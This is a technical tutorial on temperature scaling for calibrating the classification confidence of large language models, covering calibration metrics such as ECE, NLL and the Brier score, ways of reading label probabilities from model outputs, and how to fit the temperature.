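# Temperature scaling for calibrating the classification confidence of large language models

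## What is calibrated confidence, and how is it measured?

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidence by dividing its raw scores by one number, so that the probability attached to each answer comes closer to the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort support tickets into queues for billing, technical faults and account access. The model gives each ticket a queue and a probability. Tickets at 90% or more go straight to the queue, and staff read the rest. The company chose 90% because it accepts one misrouted ticket in ten. That reasoning only works if the model chooses the right queue for nine in ten of the tickets it marks 90%. If it is right for only seven in ten, the company misroutes three times as many of them as it planned for, and it may not notice for some time because nobody reads those tickets. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern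 Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) describes a medical version, in which a system passes low-confidence images to a physician, so a confident mistake goes unreviewed.

The model starts from a raw score for each option, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Suppose a ticket has logits of 4 for billing, 2 for technical faults and 1 for account access. The softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted label is billing, and the model's confidence is the probability of that label, 0.844. Temperature scaling adds one division before the softmax:

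$$\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here *z* is the list of logits and *T*, the temperature, is a positive number. With *T* = 2, the probabilities for the same ticket are 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. Practitioners fit *T* on labelled examples kept out of training (the validation split) and measure the result on examples used for neither training nor fitting (the test split). Chat products apply the same formula to make text more or less random, but the user chooses that *T*, called the decoding temperature, without using labels.

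A model is calibrated if, for every value of *p*, a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct. It is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1 can't match that outcome. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that post-training, the further training that turns a next-token predictor (a base model) into an assistant, tends to damage calibration.

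### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

Nobody can check the definition directly, because a model rarely gives exactly the same confidence twice. Instead, researchers usually sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, say ten bins each 0.1 wide, and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against the mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Meteorologists were tabulating such comparisons for rain forecasts by 1920, according to *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024).

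The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a dramatic gap may rest on three tickets. The expected calibration error (ECE) corrects for that by weighting each gap by the size of its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

There are *M* bins and *n* predictions; |*B_m*| is the number of predictions in bin *m*, acc is their accuracy, and conf is their mean confidence. Suppose the ticket model makes 100 predictions. It has a confidence of 0.95 on 60 of them and gets 48 right, for an accuracy of 0.80. It has a confidence of 0.65 on the other 40 and gets 26 right, for an accuracy of 0.65. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

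The ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' calibration, therefore also reports mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. For the tickets, this difference is 0.83 − 0.74 = 0.09. It equals the ECE because neither bin's mean confidence is below its accuracy.

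### Where ECE misleads

The ECE depends on where the bin edges fall. If a model classifies 100 tickets, each with confidence 0.70, and gets 70 right, the ECE is zero. Suppose the confidence of the 70 right answers rises to 0.701 and that of the 30 wrong ones falls to 0.699. If there is a bin edge at 0.70, the right and wrong answers are now in separate bins, and the ECE jumps to 0.42, although each confidence changed by only 0.001.

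When a multiple-choice question has four options, the highest of the four probabilities cannot be below 0.25, because they sum to one. The lowest two of ten equal-width bins therefore stay empty, and for a strong model several more are nearly empty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this by dividing 1,000 questions into 11 bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

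Small samples push the ECE up. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 tickets a confidence of 0.80. On average 16 will be right, but chance will often make it 14 or 18, and the typical gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.07. These gaps don't cancel out across bins, because the formula counts gaps in either direction as positive. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 200 predictions and 15 bins, in which the ECE was consistently large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and smaller with bins of equal count than with bins of equal width. It can also change which calibration method looks best. The paper compared three methods, including temperature scaling, on ten image classifiers. The standard ECE led to the same choice of method as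 a careful estimate of the true error for three of the classifiers. The paper's own variant, which uses as many equal-count bins as it can while accuracy still rises from bin to bin, did so for seven.

ECE can also be biased downward, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin offset each other. Using more bins reduces this bias but increases the upward bias from small samples. Minderer and colleagues found that, among image models with fitted temperatures, whether the more accurate ones had lower or higher ECE depended on the number of bins.

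It is less clear how much ECE's sensitivity to binning matters in practice. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed the ECE of two language models on multilingual multiple-choice questions with 5 to 25 bins. With 10 or more bins, the ECE for non-English languages stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for one model and between 26.8% and 28.3% for the other. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) found that on image classifiers the binned ECE closely tracks a smoothed version without the jumps. An ECE of 23% is therefore safe to read as bad calibration. Small values, which a well-fitted temperature produces, are harder to interpret. A difference between 1.5% and 2.5% on a few hundred test examples probably means very little.

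Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed, does away with bins. At every point *t* on the confidence scale it averages the errors of nearby predictions, with weights that fall off in a bell curve of width σ:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(r_i - c_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

Here *c_i* is the confidence of prediction *i*, *r_i* is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is incorrect, and *K* is the bell-shaped weight. Changing a confidence by 0.001 now changes the result only slightly. The width σ needs no manual tuning because the score never rises as σ grows, so the two are equal at exactly one value, which is the smooth ECE. Sampling noise remains, and the guarantee that Błasiok and Nakkiran prove still requires about four times as many examples to halve the error.

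Recent work on language models uses this measure. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) uses it in place of the binned version, while *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes σ at 0.05 to keep its numbers comparable with older binned results, although this somewhat weakens the measure's theoretical basis.

Both versions of ECE use only the top label's probability. If the company wants a person to see any ticket with a 10% chance of being a security breach, that probability needs to be calibrated even when another label ranks first. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) defines class-wise ECE, which covers every label. For each class, it bins all examples by the model's probability for that class and compares the average probability in each bin with how often that class is the true label. It then averages the results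 over the *K* classes.

$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{freq}_k(B_{m,k}) - \mathrm{prob}_k(B_{m,k})\bigr|$$

One example is a ten-class image classifier with a fitted temperature. A statistical test at the 1% level did not reject the hypothesis that the top label's confidence was calibrated. But the test did reject class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001), as the probabilities for one class were off in the same direction in every bin and those for another class were off in the opposite direction.

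### Calibrated and useless

Suppose the ticket model assigned every ticket a confidence of 0.74, its average accuracy, instead of 0.95 or 0.65. It would get 74 of 100 tickets right, so its ECE would be zero. But the scores wouldn't help the company decide which tickets to send to staff, because a threshold of 0.90 would send all of them and a threshold of 0.70 would send none.

Two other scores separate this model from a good one. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the true label, and it is the usual loss for fitting *T*. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probabilities and the truth:

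$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

In the first formula, *y_i* is the true label of example *i*. In the second, *y_ik* is 1 if class *k* is the true label and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better for both. Some papers, including *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), also divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so Brier scores from two papers may not be on the same scale.

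Both scores are lowest, on average, for a model that gives the true probabilities, so miscalibration raises them. They also depend on accuracy, because a calibrated model scores worse when it is less certain. With two labels, a model that always has confidence 0.74 and is right 74% of the time has an NLL of 0.57, while one that always has confidence 0.95 and is right 95% of the time has an NLL of 0.20. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy.

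The Brier score can be split exactly, and Lane gives the split as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. If we score only whether each ticket's prediction was right, the original ticket model's Brier score is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.2005. The model that always gives 0.74 has no calibration gap and no resolution, so it scores 0.1924. A model that gives the two groups 0.80 and 0.65 scores 0.1870, the best of the three. The last two models both have an ECE of zero, so the ECE does not distinguish them.

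Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this trick on a real image classifier with 1,000 classes. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as the confidence for each of 40,000 others.

| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
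| After temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Always the average accuracy | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The useless method wins easily if we compare only accuracy and ECE. The jump in NLL is large partly because the paper had to assign the leftover probability somehow and spread it evenly over the other 999 classes, which gives the true label almost nothing whenever the prediction is wrong. The Brier score is less sensitive to that choice and leads to the same conclusion. The paper concludes that one of these two scores should always be reported beside the ECE, and it lists several influential papers that gave only ECE and accuracy.

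NLL and the Brier score also have faults. One confident mistake can dominate the NLL, and a true label with probability zero makes it infinite, which Lane considers a serious problem when some of the "true" labels are wrong. The Brier score can be good even when most answers are wrong, as long as confidence is low throughout. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, this happened with one model's answers in Chinese, which had the worst ECE of any language (41.9%) but nearly the best Brier score outside English. The paper advises against interpreting either ECE or the Brier score when accuracy is no better than chance.

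The better-calibrated model is not always the better choice. Minderer and colleagues compared two image classifiers in a setting like the ticket desk, where the system can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 0.08 lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate classifier had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%. The same held in the other model families they studied, though they caution that real penalties are more complex and may give a different answer. Temperature scaling does not force a choice between accuracy and calibration, because it leaves accuracy unchanged.

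### From Cox to temperature scaling

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling back to a test that the British statistician David Cox proposed in 1958 for forecasts of yes-or-no events. The test multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by a single number β, fits β to the outcomes, and checks whether it differs from 1. Mattei and Loureiro quote Cox as saying that if β is between 0 and 1, the probabilities "vary too much". Today β would be called the inverse temperature, 1/*T*, and such forecasts would be called overconfident.

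John Platt's 1999 method was for support vector machines, classifiers whose scores are not probabilities. It fits a slope *a* and a shift *b* to turn a score *z* into the probability σ(*az* + *b*), where σ is the two-class form of the softmax. Medical statisticians still use the same two parameters to adapt a risk formula to a new population. *K-CVD as the Best-Calibrated ASCVD Risk Equation Among Three Country-Specific Equations* (2026) does this for heart-disease risk in Chinese adults, and interprets a slope below 1 as Cox did.

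Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, dropped the shift, used one slope for all classes and named the result temperature scaling. They wrote that they knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. Their paper made the method standard for neural networks, largely because such a simple correction worked so well. On a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. On a few text classifiers, it did about as well as the other methods they tested. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, now includes temperature scaling.

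## How are class probabilities obtained from a language model?

A language model produces one logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, which often holds 100,000 tokens or more. To use the model as a classifier, we keep only the logits for tokens that stand for labels. We can then apply temperature scaling to them, as we would to the logits of an image classifier, which already has one output per class.

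Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The prompt contains the review, names the two labels and ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be a label. The model computes a logit for every token that could follow the prompt. We keep the logits of "positive" and "negative", say 10 and 8, and discard the rest. A softmax over these two logits gives label probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119, so the model predicts "positive" with a confidence of 0.881.

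*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses this method to read the probabilities of the letters A to D for four-option exam questions. Post-trained models tend to open with a word such as "Sure", so the prompts placed "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn. Adding the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's) raised the ECE, computed over the probabilities of all four options, by an average of 2.7 percentage points across six post-trained models. It therefore seems unwise to fit a temperature with one prompt format and use it with another.

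Leaving out the final softmax can make the confidence useless. In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) ranked GPT-4o's labels by confidence and measured how quickly someone checking the least confident labels first would find the mistakes. A random order scores about 50 on their scale. On a political ideology task, the raw probability of the top token scored 42.4, worse than random, while the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most probable labels scored 63.3. Farr and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o often gave its chosen label a low raw probability even when the case was easy. The gap depends only on the ratio of the two labels' probabilities, so probability on other tokens doesn't affect it. Probability on other tokens doesn't affect label probabilities either.

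### Tempering before or after discarding the other tokens

We could also divide all 100,000 logits by *T*, apply the softmax to the whole vocabulary, and only then pick out the labels and rescale them. The result is the same. Write *V* for the vocabulary and *L* for the set of labels. For a label *k*,

$$\frac{\exp(z_k/T)\,\big/\sum_{j\in V}\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_{i\in L}\exp(z_i/T)\,\big/\sum_{j\in V}\exp(z_j/T)} = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{i\in L}\exp(z_i/T)}$$

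The sum over the vocabulary appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving the tempered softmax over the labels alone.

This holds for any given *T*, but the *T* that we fit can still differ. If the loss uses the true label's probability within the whole vocabulary, it splits into two parts:

$$-\log P_T(y) = -\log q_T(y) - \log S_T$$

Here *q* is the label probability and *S* is the total probability on all the labels. The second part of the loss doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among the labels, and it can be large. Suppose the film review example has 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit of −5. At *T* = 1 the two labels together hold 97.4% of the probability. At *T* = 2 they hold 2.4%, because a higher temperature slightly raises the probability of each of the 100,000 unlikely tokens. The second part of the loss rises from 0.03 to 3.72, while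 the confidence among the labels only falls from 0.881 to 0.731. Fitting *T* with this loss would rule out *T* = 2 even if 0.731 were the right confidence. The second part can also favor a higher temperature, if the most likely token is not a label but a word such as "Sure". The loss should therefore use the label probabilities.

### Log-probabilities in place of logits

Many interfaces return the logarithm of each token's probability and not its logit. For temperature scaling this makes no difference, as Mattei and Loureiro prove. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus the log of the softmax's denominator, and that denominator is the same for every token. Subtracting one constant from all the logits doesn't change a softmax, so

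$$\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_k = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p/T)_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Temperature scaling raises each label's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example for Google's interface, in which the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" gets log-probabilities of −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". As probabilities these are 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which leaves about 0.01 for other tokens. Rescaling the three to sum to 1 gives label probabilities of 0.988, 0.008 and 0.004. With *T* = 2 they become 0.869, 0.079 and 0.053.

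A bigger practical problem is that commercial interfaces return only the most likely tokens. Dong gives a limit of 20 for Gemini. If a label is not among them, we only know that its probability is no higher than that of the 20th token. Suppose two labels have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, a third label is missing, and the 20th token has a probability of 0.0004. The missing label's probability might be 0.0004 or 0.000001. At *T* = 2 this hardly affects the confidence, which is 0.835 or 0.848 respectively. But if the missing label is the true one, the loss is 4.1 or 7.0, and a few such examples can shift the fitted temperature. Entering zero for the missing label would make that loss infinite. The 20th token's probability is a sensible substitute, although it may understate the loss.

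The limit matters little when there are few labels. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks with two to five labels each. With 60 one-token labels, however, at least 40 would have no log-probability. People who run an open-weight model themselves can avoid the problem. In the same paper, a two-line change to vLLM, a popular program for running such models, excluded every token except the labels. This also saved time, because vLLM slows down as users request more log-probabilities.

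### Labels of several tokens

Reading one position is not enough if two labels begin with the same token. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* organises such labels into a trie, a tree in which each path from the root to a leaf spells out one label. Its example labels are `card_arrived`, `card_declined`, `card_in_transit` and `cash_transferred`.

At the root, only "card" and "cash" are possible, so we take a softmax over those two tokens. Suppose it gives 0.9 and 0.1. We then add "card" to the end of the prompt, run the model again and take a softmax over "_arrived", "_declined" and "_in". Suppose that gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only "_transit" can follow "card_in", and only "_transferred" can follow "cash", so each has probability 1 and we needn't run the model for them. Multiplying along each path gives 0.45 for "card_arrived", 0.27 for "card_declined", 0.18 for "card_in_transit"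 and 0.10 for "cash_transferred". These four probabilities always sum to one because the probabilities at each branching point do.

This method requires one run of the model per branching point. Because of this computation, the paper used 5 random seeds instead of its usual 10 for a task with 60 intents.

Another method is to compute the full-vocabulary probability of each complete label and rescale once at the end, which can give a different result. Suppose "card" and "cash" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The three permitted tokens after "card" have a total probability of 0.6, and "_transferred" has a probability of 0.9 after "cash". The labels that start with "card" then total 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and `cash_transferred` has 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After rescaling, `cash_transferred` has 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.143, compared with 0.10 from the trie. Neither number is obviously right, but we have to use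 the same method when fitting the temperature and when applying it.

With either method, we apply *T* last, by raising the label probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to sum to 1. Applying *T* separately at each branching point can change the predicted label.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. By the time the model reaches the answer position, that text has usually settled the matter. If it ends with "so the review is negative", the next token is almost certain to be "negative", however mixed the review was. The log-probability at that position describes the answer given one particular reasoning text *r*. The probability we want averages over all the reasoning that the model might have produced for the prompt *x*:

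$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x, r)$$

Suppose we run the model ten times on the same review. Seven chains of reasoning end in "positive" and three in "negative", and the answer token has a probability of 0.999 in every run. The average probability of "positive" over the ten runs is only 0.70.

A fitted temperature can't fix this. If nearly every answer has a confidence of 0.999, dividing the logits by *T* moves nearly all the confidences to about the same new value. The average confidence may then match the accuracy, but this doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Direct measurements of the problem are harder to find. Mattei and Loureiro, citing 2025 work by Nakkiran and colleagues, report that language models are somewhat well calibrated at answering questions after pretraining and that chain-of-thought reasoning damages this calibration.

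If the provider allows it, we can switch the reasoning off and read the probabilities of the label tokens directly. The probabilities then belong to a different classifier, which may well be less accurate.

OpenAI no longer offers log-probabilities together with reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, requesting log-probabilities from that model causes an error unless reasoning effort is set to "none". For the newer GPT-6.2, *Using GPT-6.2* says to leave out the log-probability parameters and to replace the effort setting "none" with "low". According to *Create chat completion*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older models without built-in reasoning, will shut down on 14 January 2027.

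Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in 2025, as Dong describes, but its newer models seem to lack them. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread by J_Kvt on Google's developer forum, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still does. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message indicating that log-probabilities are unavailable for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had returned them until that day. These are user reports, not official documentation.

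The evidence on Anthropic's models is older. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) treated Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet as closed models without token probabilities. As of late 2026, an open-weight model is the safest choice for anyone who needs full logits.

### Estimating label probabilities from the model's text

If a model's log-probabilities are unavailable, we can ask it the same question many times and count the labels. If 16 of 20 answers are "positive", the estimated probability is 0.80. This also works for models that reason before answering, because the model reasons anew for each answer. It requires a decoding temperature of 1, since other settings change the frequencies.

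An estimate from 20 samples is typically off by about 0.07 when the true probability is 0.80, and 500 samples would reduce that error to about 0.01. Rare labels are a worse problem. A label with a probability of 0.02 has a 67% chance of never appearing in 20 samples. Its estimated probability is then zero at every temperature, and the loss is infinite if that label is the true one. Adding a small count to every label keeps the loss finite, but the size of that count affects the fitted temperature.

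*Towards Universal Calibration* tried 20 samples per prediction on Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model. Temperature scaling handled the noise less well than the paper's own calibrator, a small network that predicts whether an answer is right. The paper attributes this to a few examples where the model is wrong and the true label's estimated probability is far too low, which strongly affect the fitted temperature. The paper also warns about the amount of computation, which grows further if we sample at each branching point of a trie.

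Asking the model to write out the probabilities takes less compute. Wang and colleagues asked for a Python dictionary with a number for every label, and received replies such as 0.99 for "positive" and 0.01 for "negative". The model generates these numbers as text, so they may not match its token probabilities or sum to one. Some models also refused to classify the sentiment or emotion of certain texts.

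To temper these numbers, we first need something that behaves like logits. Taking logarithms is enough, for the reason given above, and Wang and colleagues call this inverting the softmax. A written zero has no logarithm, so we have to replace it with a small positive number. The tempting mistake is to put the probabilities themselves into softmax(*z*/*T*) as if they were logits. That applies the softmax twice. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so with *K* labels and *T* = 1 the result can never exceed

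$$\frac{e}{K-1+e}$$

Applying a softmax to probabilities the model has already written (a double softmax) limits the highest possible confidence to 0.731 for two labels and 0.044 for 60, even if the model wrote 1.0. Fitting *T* only partly corrects this. On film reviews, the written probabilities were overconfident, so the right temperature should have been above 1. After the double softmax, Wang and colleagues obtained a fitted *T* of 0.31, which would normally indicate an underconfident model. At that temperature, the highest possible confidence with two labels is 0.962. Written probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 become 0.959 and 0.962, which are almost indistinguishable.

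With the inversion done properly, temperature scaling lowered the ECE in all nine combinations of model and task that Wang and colleagues tested with the decoding temperature at 0:

| Task | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 3.7% → 3.1% (*T* = 1.12) | 5.2% → 1.0% (*T* = 0.64) | 3.4% → 1.8% (*T* = 1.39) |
| Emotions, 6 labels | 7.1% → 3.3% (*T* = 1.26) | 7.8% → 3.9% (*T* = 0.83) | 16.9% → 4.9% (*T* = 1.75) |
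| Voice commands, 60 labels | 14.5% → 7.2% (*T* = 1.53) | 11.1% → 7.8% (*T* = 1.67) | 15.3% → 10.0% (*T* = 1.65) |

The NLL results are less favorable. For Claude 3 Sonnet on emotions, NLL rose from 2.11 to 2.30, and both values are worse than the 1.79 that equal probabilities for all six labels would give. Probabilities that the model wrote as zero are a likely cause, because a true label with almost no probability adds a lot to the average.

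It is also unclear whether written probabilities are better or worse than token probabilities. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which written confidence was better calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got the opposite result. For Llama 3.1 70B with the chat template, the ECE was 10.9% from token probabilities and 41.4% when the model stated a percentage. But their comparison puts written probabilities at a disadvantage, because they asked about each of the four options separately and presented each one as the model's own answer, which the paper shows inflates confidence.

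### The fitted temperature and the decoding temperature

The decoding temperature, which users can set between 0 and 2 according to OpenAI's API reference, affects every token the model generates. We apply the fitted temperature only to the label probabilities, after the model has finished, so it doesn't change what the model writes.

Setting the decoding temperature to the fitted value is not a substitute for computing the calibrated probabilities, because sampling a label is less accurate than choosing the most probable one. For the film review at *T* = 2, the label probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. If these are calibrated, always choosing "positive" in such cases is right 73% of the time, while sampling a label with those probabilities is right only 61% of the time (0.731² + 0.269²).

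Wang and colleagues varied the two temperatures separately. Raising the decoding temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy in eight of the nine combinations, by up to 2.2 percentage points. The fitted temperature left accuracy unchanged in all nine.

The decoding temperature can still affect the fitted *T*. Tempering by *a* and then by *b* is the same as tempering once by *a* × *b*, so if an interface applies a decoding temperature of 0.5 before it reports log-probabilities, the fitted *T* will be twice as large. This is harmless unless the decoding temperature later changes, which would make the fitted value wrong.

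## How is the temperature fitted?

Fitting the temperature means finding the *T* that gives the lowest average NLL on labelled validation examples. The language model runs once on each example, and the search over this single number then takes a fraction of a second. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Freeze the model and the prompt. This covers the model version, the chat template, the label words, any worked examples in the prompt and the decoding settings, because changing any of them can change the logits.
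2. Split the labelled examples at random into a validation split and a test split. Near-duplicates, such as two copies of one complaint, go into the same split. Worked examples from the prompt go into neither.
3. Run the model on the validation split and store the logits of the permitted labels along with each true label. For 1,000 four-option questions, that is only 4,000 logits.
4. Find the *T* that minimises the NLL on the validation split.
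5. Freeze *T* and use it for every later prediction.
6. Run the model on the test split and compare the NLL, the Brier score and the ECE with and without *T*. Do this once. Anyone who goes back to adjust the prompt after seeing the result has made the test split part of the fitting.

Software can retrain a model without the user noticing. virchan's *Temperature Scaling in Scikit-Learn* describes adding the method to that library and finding that accuracy changed in early tests, which should be impossible. It changed because the library's calibration tool was using cross-validation, which trains new copies of the classifier on parts of the data. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, users can prevent this by wrapping a finished model in a `FrozenEstimator`, but they must make sure themselves that the model has not seen the calibration data.

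For the search itself, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, recommend bisection on the logarithm of the inverse temperature β = 1/*T*. In pseudocode:

```
# z[i][k] = stored logit of label k for validation example i
# y[i]    = index of the true label of example i

function slope(beta):
    total = 0
    for each example i:
        p = softmax(beta * z[i])
        total = total + sum over k of p[k] * z[i][k] - z[i][y[i]]
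    return total / n

low, high = -16, 16                  # range for log(beta)
repeat 30 times:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
    if slope(exp(mid)) > 0:
        high = mid                   # beta is too large
    else:
        low = mid                    # beta is too small
T = 1 / exp((low + high) / 2)
```

### The loss and its slope

The function `slope` is the derivative of the loss with respect to β. For *n* validation examples with logits *z* and true labels *y*, the loss is

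$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log\sum_k \exp(\beta z_{ik}) - \beta z_{i,y_i}\Bigr]$$

Write *p_ik* for the tempered probability of label *k* in example *i*. Mattei and Loureiro derive the first two derivatives:

$$\mathcal{L}'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_k p_{ik}\,z_{ik} - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr] \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}''(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_{k\sim p_i}(z_{ik})$$

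The first derivative of the loss with respect to β is the average logit of a label drawn at random from the tempered probabilities, minus the average logit of the true label. The second derivative is the average variance of that randomly drawn logit. A variance can't be negative, so the loss is convex, and a descent method can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The loss is strictly convex unless all labels have equal logits in every validation example, in which case it is flat.

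The loss is not convex in *T*. As *T* grows, the probabilities approach 1/*K* for each of the *K* labels, so the loss levels off at log *K*, which a convex curve can't do once it has started to rise. The loss still has only one minimum in *T*, because it has only one in β = 1/*T*, and switching from β to *T* only stretches and reverses the horizontal axis.

Multiplying the first derivative by β gives a more useful reading of the optimum:

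$$\beta\,\mathcal{L}'(\beta) = \underbrace{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log p_{i,y_i}}_{\text{observed loss}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_k p_{ik}\log p_{ik}\Bigr)}_{\text{expected loss}}$$

The expected loss is the average NLL if the true labels came from the tempered probabilities. At the best β the slope is zero, so the observed and expected losses are equal. If the observed loss is higher, the probabilities are too extreme for the model's mistakes, and *T* should go up. Statisticians call this kind of fit moment matching because it makes an average computed from the model equal to the same average computed from the data.

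### Ten film reviews

Suppose the validation split contains ten film reviews, each with two possible labels. For each review, the predicted label's logit is 4 higher than the other label's, so the confidence is σ(4) = 0.982, where σ is the two-class softmax. The model gets eight of the ten right.

With *T* = 1, each right answer adds 0.018 to the loss and each wrong one adds 4.018, for an average of 0.818. The average would be only 0.090 if the model were right as often as its confidence of 0.982 implies. For these reviews, the slope of the average loss with respect to β = 1/*T* is 4 × (σ(4β) − 0.8). This is zero when σ(4/*T*) = 0.8, which gives *T* = 4/ln 4, or about 2.89.

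| *T* | Confidence | Observed loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.818 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.527 | 0.365 |
| 2.89 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.513 | 0.582 |

At the fitted temperature, confidence equals accuracy. The match is exact because all ten reviews have the same logit gap. When the gaps vary, the single *T* is a compromise between the temperatures that would best fit each gap.

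The loss is fairly flat around its minimum. At *T* = 4 it is only 0.013 above its lowest value, although the confidence is 7 percentage points lower. A small validation split therefore leaves *T* quite uncertain. If the model had got nine reviews right, *T* would have been 1.82.

### Solvers

The problem is simple enough that almost any optimization method can solve it. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations of a conjugate gradient solver, and noted that fitting the temperature with even a naive line search was faster than fitting any of the other calibration methods they tried. According to Mattei and Loureiro, their original code used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from successive slopes and uses it to choose each step. Scikit-learn uses Brent's method, which fits parabolas to recent points and switches to a slower, safer search when that doesn't help.

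L-BFGS remains common, but a small learning rate can make it stop far from the minimum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide to fast decision models, gives a short PyTorch program that starts at *T* = 1.5 and runs at most 50 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01. PyTorch multiplies each L-BFGS step by the learning rate, so each iteration after the first covers only 1% of the estimated distance to the minimum. On the ten film reviews, the program would stop near *T* = 1.7, far from the correct 2.89. A learning rate of 1 with a line search avoids this. The *TemperatureScaler* in TorchUncertainty, a Python library for uncertainty estimation, defaults to a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 iterations, both higher than in Roitman's program.

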